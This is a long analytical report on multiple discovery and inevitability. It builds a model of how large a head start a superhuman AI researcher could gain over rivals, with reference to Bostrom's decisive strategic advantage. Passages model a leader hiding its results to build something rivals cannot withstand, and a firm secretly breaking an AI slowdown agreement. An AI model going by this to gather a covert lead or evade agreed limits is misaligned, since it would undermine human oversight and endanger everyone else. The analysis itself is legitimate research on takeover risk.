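# Inevitable discoveries and the strategic value of making them early

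## Inevitable discoveries and the question of timing

A multiple discovery, or *multiple*, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. A discovery that only one person or team makes is a *singleton*. The standard example of a multiple is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out in the second half of the seventeenth century. The telephone is another. On 14 February 1876 a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application for it, and on the same day a lawyer for Elisha Gray filed a caveat (a notice that an inventor intends to seek a patent) for a nearly identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent.

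Cases like these have led many writers to conclude that most discoveries would have been made by someone else if not by the person who made them. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Gray would have invented it. But an inevitable discovery may be two years away or sixty, and whoever makes a large number of discoveries decades early could be in a very strong position until others catch up. A mind much more capable than any human's, such as an advanced AI system might have, could therefore make a difference even if others would eventually have made all the same discoveries.

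### The inevitability claim

The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber drew attention in 1917 to multiples, which are discoveries and inventions that two or more people make independently. In 1922 the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists about 150 of them. The list includes the calculus, the telephone, oxygen (Scheele and Priestley, both 1774), the prediction of Neptune (Adams and Leverrier, both 1845) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace, both 1858). Ogburn explained multiples by arguing that existing knowledge and technique limit what anyone can invent, however urgent the need. He thought the steamboat was very probable once the boat and the steam engine existed. He was less sure about the wheel, which he believed people had invented only once.

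The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the claim its classic form in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Discoveries become "virtually inevitable", he wrote, when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The idea was itself a multiple discovery. Merton counted Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had put it forward over the previous century or so, and he traced some of its ingredients back to Francis Bacon.

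In a 1961 paper, Merton had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so that singletons are the cases that need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* illustrates his reasoning with the discoveries of Henry Cavendish, many of which remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. On this view, most singletons had no second discoverer only because the first one published. The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up the idea by calling singletons "forestalled multiples", and reports Merton's argument that scientists' anxiety about priority is evidence for it. Scientists would have no cause to worry about being *scooped* (beaten to publication by another team working on the same result) if nobody were close behind.

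That argument is plausible for much of science, but it makes the general claim very hard to refute. If every singleton counts as a multiple that publication cut short, no number of singletons can count against the claim, so the evidence has to come from something other than lists of discoveries.

Merton was more careful about inevitability than many who cite him. He pointed out that historians know which scientists solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Nobody could therefore say how many scientists, and of what ability, it takes to make a solution probable within a given time. If a funding agency cut the number too far, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He was writing about research grants and warning officials not to treat duplicated effort as waste, but this is still the paper's most important qualification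 for this report, because it ties the date of a discovery to the amount of talent working on it.

He also maintained that genius matters. He proposed that other scientists would eventually rediscover what a genius had found, but that it would take a group of them. In his terms, one great scientist is the functional equivalent of "a considerable array of other scientists" of varying talent.

### The Mechanize essay and a reply to it

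The strongest recent version of the claim comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work in the economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on lens grinding, and that people discover this order rather than choose it. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay.

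They offer two kinds of evidence. One is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, an ocean apart, both found the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The other is convergence between societies that had no contact. The people Cortés met in Mexico in 1519 had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, a zero, currency and a tax bureaucracy.

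Barnett and his co-authors also discuss technologies that people seem to have stopped. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. They grant that human cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge. They conclude that AI agents that fully replace human labour will arrive regardless of who builds them, and that it is better for this to happen sooner.

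Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, rejects both the history and the moral. His title compares the doctrine to Calvin's predestination, which he thinks also relieves people of blame for what they do. He accepts that when a new technology appears, many clever people will see the next step at once, but he denies that technologies must arrive in a fixed order. Mesoamerican peoples put wheels on toys but never on carts, although they built wide, straight causeways. The Incas used llamas to carry goods but never to pull anything. Drago responds to the objection that the wheel did eventually arrive by arguing that a claim with no time limit is unfalsifiable, since any missing technology could still be on its way.

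He argues for *differential technological development*, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others so that, for instance, a defence is ready before the corresponding threat. He cites the subsidies that supported renewable energy before it could compete on price, and the Apollo programme, which he credits with producing technologies that might otherwise have arrived decades later.

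Drago's examples seriously weaken the idea of a fixed order, but they do less to weaken the idea that useful technologies get invented eventually. The dispute is over whether people can steer technology, and neither side discusses what a mind far more capable than its rivals could gain by being early. Both sides agree that the timing of inventions can change, which matters for that question. Barnett and his co-authors say that barriers cause delay and that their own company can speed up automation, and Drago says that determined effort can bring a technology forward by decades.

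### The argument against a superhuman lead

People who think about advanced AI often worry that one system, or whoever controls it, could pull far ahead of everyone else. The inevitability claim seems to offer some reassurance here. Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Different people have made many discoveries independently, often at nearly the same time.
2. So if the actual discoverer had been absent, someone else would have made the discovery.
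3. So discoveries do not depend on individual genius. They depend on accumulated knowledge, tools and attention.
4. What would set a superhuman intellect apart from human researchers is, in effect, more genius.
5. So a superhuman intellect would gain little over the researchers around it, and could not turn its discoveries into a decisive lead.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its first three steps have a long history in print, and Merton described and criticised the extreme version, on which geniuses are altogether dispensable. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, including the superhuman case, in this form, though some related arguments come close. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet objected that the usual story of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, equates intelligence with the problem-solving ability of individual agents.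 *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, questioned what the word "individual" added to that objection. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, an online essay, considers whether a small organisation could plausibly build human-level AI before Google or the US Department of Defense. Both disputes concern how much a single agent or a small group can do, and neither depends on cases of multiple discovery.

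The technical name for the "decisive lead" in the last step is *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI system that destroyed human civilization and perished along with it would not have had one. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might well be insufficient today, and the advantage may have to hold against future attacks as well as present ones.

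History has few possible examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Even in the Industrial Revolution, according to AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, there were always several leading nations, and they kept one another in check. In a discussion of Bostrom's chapter under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce such an advantage, particularly if they surprised most of the world. If change was slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

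### Why inevitability leaves the date open

The argument goes wrong between its second and third steps. The claim that someone else would have made the discovery leaves out when they would have made it. Suppose that the chance $p$ of someone finding a certain result is the same every year. The chance that someone has found it after $t$ years is then $1-(1-p)^t$, which approaches certainty as $t$ grows, for any $p$ above zero. The average wait is two years if $p$ is one half and fifty years if $p$ is one in fifty, although in the second case the chance of discovery within a century is still about 87 per cent. Both results are inevitable in the sense that matters to the inevitability claim, but a person who had the second one at the start would have it to themselves for fifty years on average.

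A result's *rediscovery rate* is the chance per year that someone else finds it independently. A party's *head start* is the time between when it reaches a result and when its rivals would have reached it unaided. A result is inevitable as long as its rediscovery rate is not zero.

In 1922, Ogburn asked why the airplane had not come ten years earlier. He answered that nobody can describe the conditions for an invention fully enough to predict closely when it will come, and that people use the word "chance" for the conditions they don't know.

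Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that the effect of a discovery is to make information available sooner than it otherwise would have been. The value of a discovery is then the value of having the information early, which can be far smaller than the value of the information itself. He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. If another mathematician would soon have proved the theorem, the medallist made the proof available only slightly earlier, and in most cases the world gained little from that.

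Bostrom used this account to argue about priorities. He wanted talented people to put off some of the eternal questions and work on making sure that humanity has competent successors. In a race between rivals, however, the same account supports hurrying. He allows that getting a solution even slightly sooner can be immensely valuable when someone uses it at once, or when it is the basis for further work that is both important and urgent. A new weapon meets the first condition, and a method that speeds up all later research meets the second. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, an online essay addressed to researchers, similarly argues that a result someone else would have found shortly afterwards probably made little difference, so anyone who wants to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to. That argument depends on how soon someone else would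 have found the result.

Merton's two qualifications were that a genius can do the work of many ordinary scientists, and that the probability of solving a problem within a given time depends on how many people work on it and how competent they are. If both are true, adding a superhuman intellect to a field is like adding many scientists to it, and each discovery can be expected sooner. The theory of multiples doesn't determine how much sooner.

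The argument holds only if people find things almost as soon as it is possible to find them. Barnett and his co-authors say that technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. If this pattern were general, nobody who had to wait for the same tools as everyone else could get very far ahead on any one technology. But two years is a long time in a military or commercial contest, and a mind that could also produce the missing tools would not have to wait for them.

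### The gap, the delay and the catch-up time

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three lengths of time. The *gap between independent discoverers* is the time between the first person finding a result and the second finding it without help. The *discovery delay* is the time between a result coming within reach and someone finding it. The *catch-up time* is the time rivals need to match a result once they know that it exists or how it works.

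An invented case shows how much these intervals can differ. Suppose a drug became possible to make in 2000, when chemists first had all the necessary techniques. One laboratory finds it in 2012 and another, independently, in 2013. The gap is one year and the discovery delay is twelve. Now suppose a far more capable researcher had found the drug in 2001, eleven years ahead of the first laboratory. If it had put the drug on sale in 2003, and competitors had needed a year to analyse and copy it, the catch-up time would have been one year and its monopoly would have lasted three years, from 2001 to 2004. Nobody could work out the eleven-year head start or the three-year monopoly from the record of the two laboratories, which contains only the one-year gap.

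If the yearly chance of discovery stayed constant from the moment a result came within reach, the average gap between discoveries would equal the average delay, and a long list of near-simultaneous discoveries would be good evidence that delays are short. But the chance can change with attention, Merton's second condition, which can arrive long after the necessary knowledge and tools. A problem may sit untouched for thirty years, then become fashionable and be solved by two teams in the same month.

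Lists of multiple discoveries also over-represent short gaps between them, because nobody has a reason to make a discovery again once it is published. Long gaps appear mainly when the first discovery went unnoticed. For example, Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in the 1860s, and Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at them again in 1900.

Rivals usually need much less time to catch up with a discovery than to make it from nothing. Once they know that something is possible, they know where to put their effort, and they can learn a good deal more from a finished product. A head start can therefore end early if rivals learn of the result. From then on, the leader keeps the result to itself for the remainder of the head start or for the catch-up time, whichever is shorter.

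Everything so far concerns a single result, but a decisive strategic advantage would presumably take many. A party's *lead in ideas* is the number of useful results it holds that its rivals lack. Its *lead in clock time* is the time its rivals need to reach its current position. A party with a lead of a hundred results is two years ahead if its rivals find fifty of them a year on their own. If the rivals can instead copy two hundred a year from what they see of the leader's products, the lead is six months, and the leader has that long to use the results to build something its rivals cannot withstand.

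## A simple model of how far ahead a faster researcher gets

A short time between independent discoveries of the same result limits some kinds of lead much more tightly than others. A small model illustrates the difference, using numbers that are not estimates of how fast anyone does research.

Suppose ten rival teams are looking for the same result, and each has a constant rate of 0.05 a year of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that a given team has found the result after $t$ years is then $1-e^{-0.05t}$, a continuous version of the formula in the previous section. The rates of independent teams add up, so the ten together have a rate of 0.5 a year, and the first team finds the result after $1/0.5=2$ years on average.

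Economists have modelled competition for patents this way for decades. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces the practice to papers by Loury in 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980, in which a firm that invests more can expect to innovate sooner. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) derives a firm's chance of being first, which is its rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

### A single result

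If a researcher 100 times as fast as one team joins the search, its rate is 5 a year, so it finds the result in 0.2 years on average, or about ten weeks. Its share of the total rate is 5 out of 5.5, so it has a 91 per cent chance of being first.

If the fast researcher makes the discovery first and keeps it secret, the rivals still need two more years on average. Their rate of discovery is constant, so past failures bring them no closer to the result. Similarly, someone rolling a die until they get a six needs six more rolls on average, even after twenty failures. More speed therefore makes the fast researcher first more often, but it does not lengthen the average head start.

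| Fast researcher's speed | Its average time to find the result | Its chance of being first | Average head start when it is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 teams | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |
| 100 teams | 0.2 years | 91% | 2 years |
| 1,000 teams | 0.02 years (about a week) | 99% | 2 years |

Individual head starts vary a lot around these averages. Half end within 17 months, and one in ten lasts longer than 4.6 years.

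The head start depends only on the rivals' rate. If tools made each of the ten teams ten times faster, the head start would fall from two years to 0.2 years. This is why rivals' access to similar AI systems matters so much.

The world as a whole also gains little from extra speed on one result because, as Bostrom pointed out, a discovery only makes information available sooner. *Distributional Competition* (2026), a theoretical study that includes patent races among its cases, contrasts this with each firm's interest in winning the whole prize. In the model here, a researcher worth 100 teams brings the result forward by about 1.8 years on average, and one worth 1,000 teams adds only two months to that.

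### Many results at once

A fast researcher can accumulate results. Suppose it runs ten copies of itself, each equivalent to 100 teams and working on a different problem. Together they find 50 results a year. If the researcher keeps them all secret and each stays exclusive for two years on average, it will eventually hold about 100 results that nobody else has. This follows from Little's law in queueing theory, by which the number held equals the yearly rate of new results multiplied by the average time each stays exclusive. The stock would be about 39 results after one year, 63 after two and 92 after five.

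With a hundred copies, the researcher finds 500 results a year and holds about 1,000 at a time, each still with a two-year head start. A historian who looked only at the gaps between independent discoverers would see two years in both cases and could not tell that one leader held ten times as many results as the other. The gaps seen in multiples therefore limit the length of each lead, but not the number of leads one party can hold at once.

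The calculation also overstates the rivals' capacity. If the leader holds 1,000 results and ten teams are still looking for each of them, there must be 10,000 rival teams, unless teams can work on several problems at full strength. With only 1,000 teams, the rivals would together find 50 results a year. The leader would find 500, so its stock would grow by at least 450 a year without levelling off.

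Other assumptions overstate the leader's advantage. The model assumes a steady supply of useful problems that the leader can solve with its existing tools. If there were only 300 such problems, a hundred copies would solve most of them in the first year, and after that the leader could go no faster than new problems became solvable. The model also assumes that the results are valuable, but a thousand minor improvements may be worth less than one good one.

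### Results that build on one another

So far the model has assumed that discoveries are independent, but many depend on earlier ones. A new drug may depend on a new way of measuring a protein, which may depend on a better microscope. Suppose a technology requires ten steps that must be done in order. If each step takes the rivals two years, they need 20 years in total.

How long the fast researcher needs depends on how much of each step is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments. Suppose experiments take up 10 per cent of each step and greater intelligence can't shorten them. Even if the thinking took no time, the researcher would need 0.2 years for each two-year step and two years for the ten-step chain, so it would finish 18 years ahead of its rivals. If experiments took up half of each step, it would need at least ten years, and its lead would be at most ten years.

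This is an application of Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. He was considering how much faster a computer program runs when many processors share the work. If a fraction $p$ of the running time benefits from a speed-up by a factor $s$, and the rest stays as it was, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

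$S$ cannot exceed $1/(1-p)$, however large $s$ becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on using AI to design computer chips, works through a case in which generating a design takes a fifth of the total time. Generating designs 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and generating them infinitely fast would raise that to 1.25.

The researcher in the earlier example was ten times as fast as its ten rivals together, so $s=10$. The table shows how it and a researcher with unlimited thinking speed would do on the chain.

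| Share of each step that nobody can shorten | Rivals | Researcher ten times as fast | Researcher with unlimited thinking speed | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 2 years | 0 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 20 years | 3.8 years | 2 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 11 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 18.2 years | 18 years | 2 years |

Unlike the lead from a single result, leads in a chain add up, because rivals cannot start on the second result until they have found the first. In the 10 per cent case, the leader is at most 1.8 years ahead after the first step, 3.6 years after the second, and so on. Rival teams are usually within two years of each other on any one step, but this does not limit how far ahead the leader can get. Those teams are close because they all start from the same published results, whereas the leader starts from results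 that only it has.

The leader is also less likely to lose a race through bad luck when it involves a chain of discoveries. If the race depended only on constant chances of discovery, the ten rivals would beat the researcher worth 100 teams to a single result about one time in eleven, but to the end of a ten-step chain only about twice in a million races.

The rivals need only 20 years because they share every step with one another. If each of the ten teams kept its steps secret, each step would take a team 20 years on average, and the first team to finish the chain would typically need more than a century. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which new records come partly from radical breaks and partly from refining the current best. It predicts that open systems set records faster than comparable closed ones. It also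 predicts that people with access to the frontier break records at a rate that falls in proportion to $1/\ln n$, while everyone else's rate falls in proportion to $1/n$. At $n = 1{,}000$, these expressions are about 0.14 and 0.001. The gap between insiders and outsiders therefore widens over time, which supports the idea that leads accumulate when only one party can build on the latest results.

### How firm the limit on experiments is

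A faster researcher's lead over a chain of steps depends heavily on the share of time that nobody can shorten, which surely differs between fields. A mathematician may need no experiments. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug is safe over ten years has to follow patients for ten years, at least with present methods. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026), economists who study investments with delayed outcomes, give the example of the New Horizons probe, which left Earth in 2006 and passed Pluto in 2015.

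Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, relies on limits of this kind in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a footnote quoted in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he says he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but its effect to "eventually be limited by non-intelligence factors". A critic in the same discussion doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That doubt is reasonable for many experiments. A better theory might predict an outcome well enough that no trial is needed, and a better instrument might give a reliable answer in a week instead of a year. A researcher with enough money could also start the experiments for step five before step four had finished, by preparing for several likely answers at once. But each of these is itself a research problem that takes time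 to solve.

Some of the present limits come from people, not physics. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to teams of AI agents. In its model, the fixed part is the share of a task that is new enough to need human thought, which adding agents does not speed up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) contains some evidence of a similar effect. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the median estimate among 130 research employees in March was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower and that lines of code overstate the gain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint, and the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. These are a company's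 figures about its own product, and part of the difference between them may come from the quality of the code. A superhuman researcher that could reliably review its own work would remove this limit, though it would still have to wait for its experiments.

In a well-known response to Amdahl's law, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people often use a faster computer to solve larger problems in the same time, rather than the same problems in less time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies this to AI agents, which can take on more routine tasks even where they can't finish a difficult one any sooner. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its Claude model made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and people would probably not have done it at all. A researcher that has to wait for its experiments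 can likewise run many projects side by side. Experiment time therefore limits the speed of each chain but not, by itself, the number of chains a leader can pursue.

### When rivals' chances are not constant

The constant rate is the least realistic assumption in the model. Researchers learn from failure, and a team that has ruled out nine approaches is presumably closer to the answer than one that has just begun. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) criticised earlier patent models for leaving this out. It argued that if past work doesn't affect a firm's present chance of discovery, "no firm can ever pull ahead", and the contest isn't really a race.

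The head start can be much shorter if the rivals' rate of discovery rises with experience. Suppose, in the extreme case, that the rivals need exactly two years of work. If they have already done eighteen months when the fast researcher starts, and the fast researcher needs 0.2 years, its head start is less than four months. In this version of the model, a fast researcher gets the longest head start on problems that its rivals have not started.

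Fudenberg and his co-authors then showed how experience could also lengthen a lead. In their first model, two firms work at the same intensity and each firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent, so the firm that started earlier always has the better chance. If the firms cannot both profit from racing to the end, the later one gives up at once, however small the other's lead. In a second version, the research has two stages, and a firm that is behind may stay in because it could finish the first stage by luck and take the lead. In a third, firms choose how hard to work but see their rivals' progress only after a delay. A firm that is one step behind may try to catch up before the leader can react, but a firm two steps behind drops out.

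If rivals behave like this, a clear lead discourages them and so lasts longer than the simple model suggests. This result depends on rivals having only money at stake. A company can leave a market it no longer expects to win, but a government that fears a rival's new weapon is more likely to spend whatever it takes to catch up. Later models of races in stages sometimes keep the constant rate for convenience. For instance, each contestant in *Chasing Contests* (2024) needs two breakthroughs, which arrive at the same rate because the model leaves out accumulated knowledge.

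### Results that few others pursue

The model also gives every result the same rate. If that were true, and if each result stayed open to discovery for a similar time, the number of independent discoverers per result would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) instead found a long tail in four collections of multiples, including Merton's own list of 264. A few results had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict. The paper attributes this to discoveries not being independent of one another. Differences in rate between results could also produce a long tail, since fashionable problems attract many more teams than neglected ones.

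If rediscovery rates differ between results, the average head start is longer than you would calculate from the average rate. Suppose half of the leader's results have a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a year and the other half a rate of 0.05. Head starts average two years for the first half and twenty for the second, so the overall average is eleven years. Calculating from the average rate of 0.275 would give only about 3.6 years. A leader that found 50 results a year, half of each kind, would eventually hold about 550 that nobody else had found, and 500 of those would have the lower rate. If nobody else is looking for a result, its head start lasts until someone starts looking and finds it.

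Results may be neglected because they are not worth much, so the long head starts matter only if the leader can recognise valuable problems that others have overlooked.

### Results that leak

All of this assumes that the leader can keep its results secret. In the model, leaks have the same effect as adding another team. If each result has a leak rate of 0.5 a year on top of a rediscovery rate of 0.5, the average time for which the leader has it alone falls from two years to one. A leader finding 50 results a year then has 50 results to itself at any time, down from 100. Leaks shorten the lead even more when the discoveries form a chain. Rivals who learned the tenth step in enough detail to reproduce it could skip much of the 20 years, because they would no longer have to discover the first nine.

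Even the news that a result exists can help rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a model by Choi in which firms don't know how hard the first stage of a project is. When one firm succeeds, the others learn that the stage is probably easier than they had thought, which always benefits them in the model.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following AI programme, gives a formula for catching up when knowledge spreads. The follower advances at its own steady pace $a$ and also gains from diffusion in proportion to the gap $G$, with a coefficient $\delta$. The time it needs to close the gap with a leader that has stopped is

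$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

In the earlier example, rivals find 50 results a year by themselves, so they need two years to close a gap of 100 and would need twenty to close a gap of 1,000. If they also copy the leader's results at a rate of half the remaining gap per year, those times fall to 1.4 and 4.8 years. Ten times as many secrets then keep the leader ahead only about three and a half times as long, because the rivals have more to copy.

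Whether a leader would keep its results secret depends on what it stands to gain. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent and license it, or hide it. Firms hide it when the reward for winning is very large and the law strongly protects those who secretly used an invention before someone else patented it. With a more moderate reward, or weaker protection for secret users, they patent and license. A decisive strategic advantage would be an extremely large reward, and the contest for it takes place partly outside the reach of patent law, so this model gives some reason to expect secrecy there.

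Secrecy also affects how hard rivals work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms that have agreed to develop AI slowly for safety. If one secretly goes at full speed, the other keeps to the slower pace until it finds out. The cheating firm's advantage grows exponentially with the time until detection. When the danger is moderate, the agreement holds only if the firms can detect cheating soon enough.

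### What extra resources buy

A researcher "worth 100 teams" works as fast as 100 teams, which may take far more than 100 times one team's computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models AI research inside a company, includes a case in which quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed. A researcher with 100 times one team's computing power would then be worth ten teams, the same as its ten rivals combined. To be worth 100 teams, it would need 10,000 times one team's computing power. But in the paper's scenario, more capable systems also make better use of the same computing power. Research there goes ten times as fast once AI outperforms top human experts as it did when AI had just automated coding.

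If the square-root rule held separately for each problem, it would favour working on many problems at once. A researcher with 10,000 teams' worth of computing power could put all of it into one problem at a time and find five results a year. If it split that power across a hundred problems, it would do the work of ten teams on each and find 50 a year, though it would lose more of the individual races. If the rule instead applied to the company's research as a whole, spreading the work would bring no such gain.

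### Results that are useful only together

Some technologies need many results at once. Suppose that a weapon needs ten results that don't depend on one another, that the leader has all ten, and that the rivals find each after two years on average. The rivals cannot build the weapon until they find the last result, which takes an average of $2\times(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10})$, or about 5.9 years. If the weapon needed 100 results, the average would be about 10.4 years. The leader therefore keeps the combination to itself for longer, on average, than it keeps any single result. Records of how quickly people rediscover single results would not show this directly.

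That calculation assumes the rivals have ten teams working on each missing result from the start. Rivals who did not know which results they needed would take longer. But they might not need the same ten results, since a different combination could produce a comparable weapon, and the more such combinations there are, the sooner they would find one.

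## Counts of independent discovery and the gaps between discoverers

In the model, a leader's average head start depends on how quickly its rivals would have found the same result. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because publishing a discovery usually ends the search for it. Researchers have instead measured the years between independent discoverers and counted the discoveries with more than one discoverer. The number of discoverers is the better guide to the rivals' rate.

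### Years between discoverers

Robin Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2018) collects cases in which the gap between discoverers ranged from less than a year to thirteen centuries. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Their work came out in 1712 and 1713, after both had died, and historians who have looked for contact between them think they worked independently. The table takes its mathematical cases from Whitty and its inventions and their dates from Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), a post on his site Construction Physics.

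| Result | Earlier | Later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli numbers | Seki, 1712 | Bernoulli, 1713 | 1 year |
| Electron microscope | A team in Berlin, 1931 | Rüdenberg, 1932 | 1 year |
| Steam turbine | De Laval, 1882 | Parsons, 1884 (a different type) | 2 years |
| Max-flow min-cut theorem, on the capacity of networks | Ford and Fulkerson, 1954 | Kotzig, 1956 (a restricted version) | 2 years |
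| Idea of the transistor | Lilienfeld, 1926 | Bell Labs, 1948 | 22 years |
| Clausen–von Staudt theorem, on Bernoulli numbers | Clausen and von Staudt, 1840 | Ramanujan, 1911 (without proof) | 71 years |
| O'Nan–Scott theorem, on groups of permutations | Jordan, 1870 (most of it) | O'Nan and Scott, 1979 | 109 years |
| Semiregular tilings of the plane | Kepler, 1619 | Robin, 1887 | 268 years |

Long gaps, like the one before the rediscovery of Mendel's laws, occur when later discoverers don't know about the earlier work. Mathematicians had overlooked Jordan's result, perhaps because, as Peter Cameron suggests, it was of little use until they had classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The transistor was delayed for a different reason. Julius Lilienfeld patented the idea, but the materials of the 1920s would almost certainly not have allowed anyone to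 build a working one, even from a better description.

The largest collection of cases seems to show that the gaps have been shrinking. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 multiples. Kevin Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, reports Simonton's findings that multiples had become more frequent over the centuries and that the time between the first and last discoverer had shrunk. Kelly also cites the economist Adam Jaffe, who studied disputes between patent applicants over who invented something first. In 45 per cent of them, both parties could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 per cent within a year.

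These figures are weaker evidence of short head starts than they seem, because records of multiples favour short gaps, and the effect can be large. Suppose that the news takes one year to reach the rivals, who then give up. If the rivals together have a rate of 0.5 discoveries a year, the recorded gaps average about five and a half months. If their rate is only 0.05, the recorded gaps average about six months. Yet without the news, the rivals would have taken an average of two years in the first case and twenty in the second. The two cases differ much more in how often there is a second discoverer at all, which is 39 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower.

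The same effect could explain why gaps have shrunk. If the rivals' rate stayed at 0.05 a year but the news took 20 years to reach them, the recorded gaps would average more than eight years. Faster communication alone would be enough to cut that average to six months. But on its own it would also have made multiples rarer, and Simonton found more of them, so rivals probably did get quicker too, though there may also just have been more discoveries to list. Patent disputes exclude long gaps even more strictly, since they arise only when two parties apply at about the same time, and a rival who would have needed another fifteen years never applies.

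Many multiples also go unrecorded, which makes lists too short. Kelly quotes a note by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions when he saw that other people had started on them. Some researchers never publish, some work in secret, and others publish in places or languages that few people read. When someone unknowingly repeats a known result, other scientists tend to treat it as a confirmation. Lists also include some entries that don't belong, because the second inventor knew about the first. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanizing rubber, but according to Potter, Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made.

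Even when measured accurately, the gap between discoverers can be much shorter than the delay before the discovery. Whitty points out that an "unlocking idea" often comes before a simultaneous discovery. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann published a plan for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. Two mathematicians completed the proof independently in 1896. Whitty calls their proofs inevitable after 1859, but they came 37 years later. A mathematician who carried out Riemann's plan in 1860 would have been 36 years ahead, but the proof may also have needed mathematics that others developed in the meantime. Similarly, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between primes in 2013, using a breakthrough from 2005.

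### Major inventions from 1800 to 1970

Potter set out to measure how common multiples are among important inventions. He started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which covers inventions that had a profound, global and lasting effect, and kept those from 1800 to 1970, about 190 in all. He then looked for rivals to each one and sorted what he found into three categories:

- Someone else had described the same basic idea. Lilienfeld's transistor patent counts, because it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. A wish for a solid-state amplifier would not have counted.
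- Someone else had made a serious attempt. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did, but he failed.
- Someone else had succeeded or come close, as Joseph Swan did with the light bulb.

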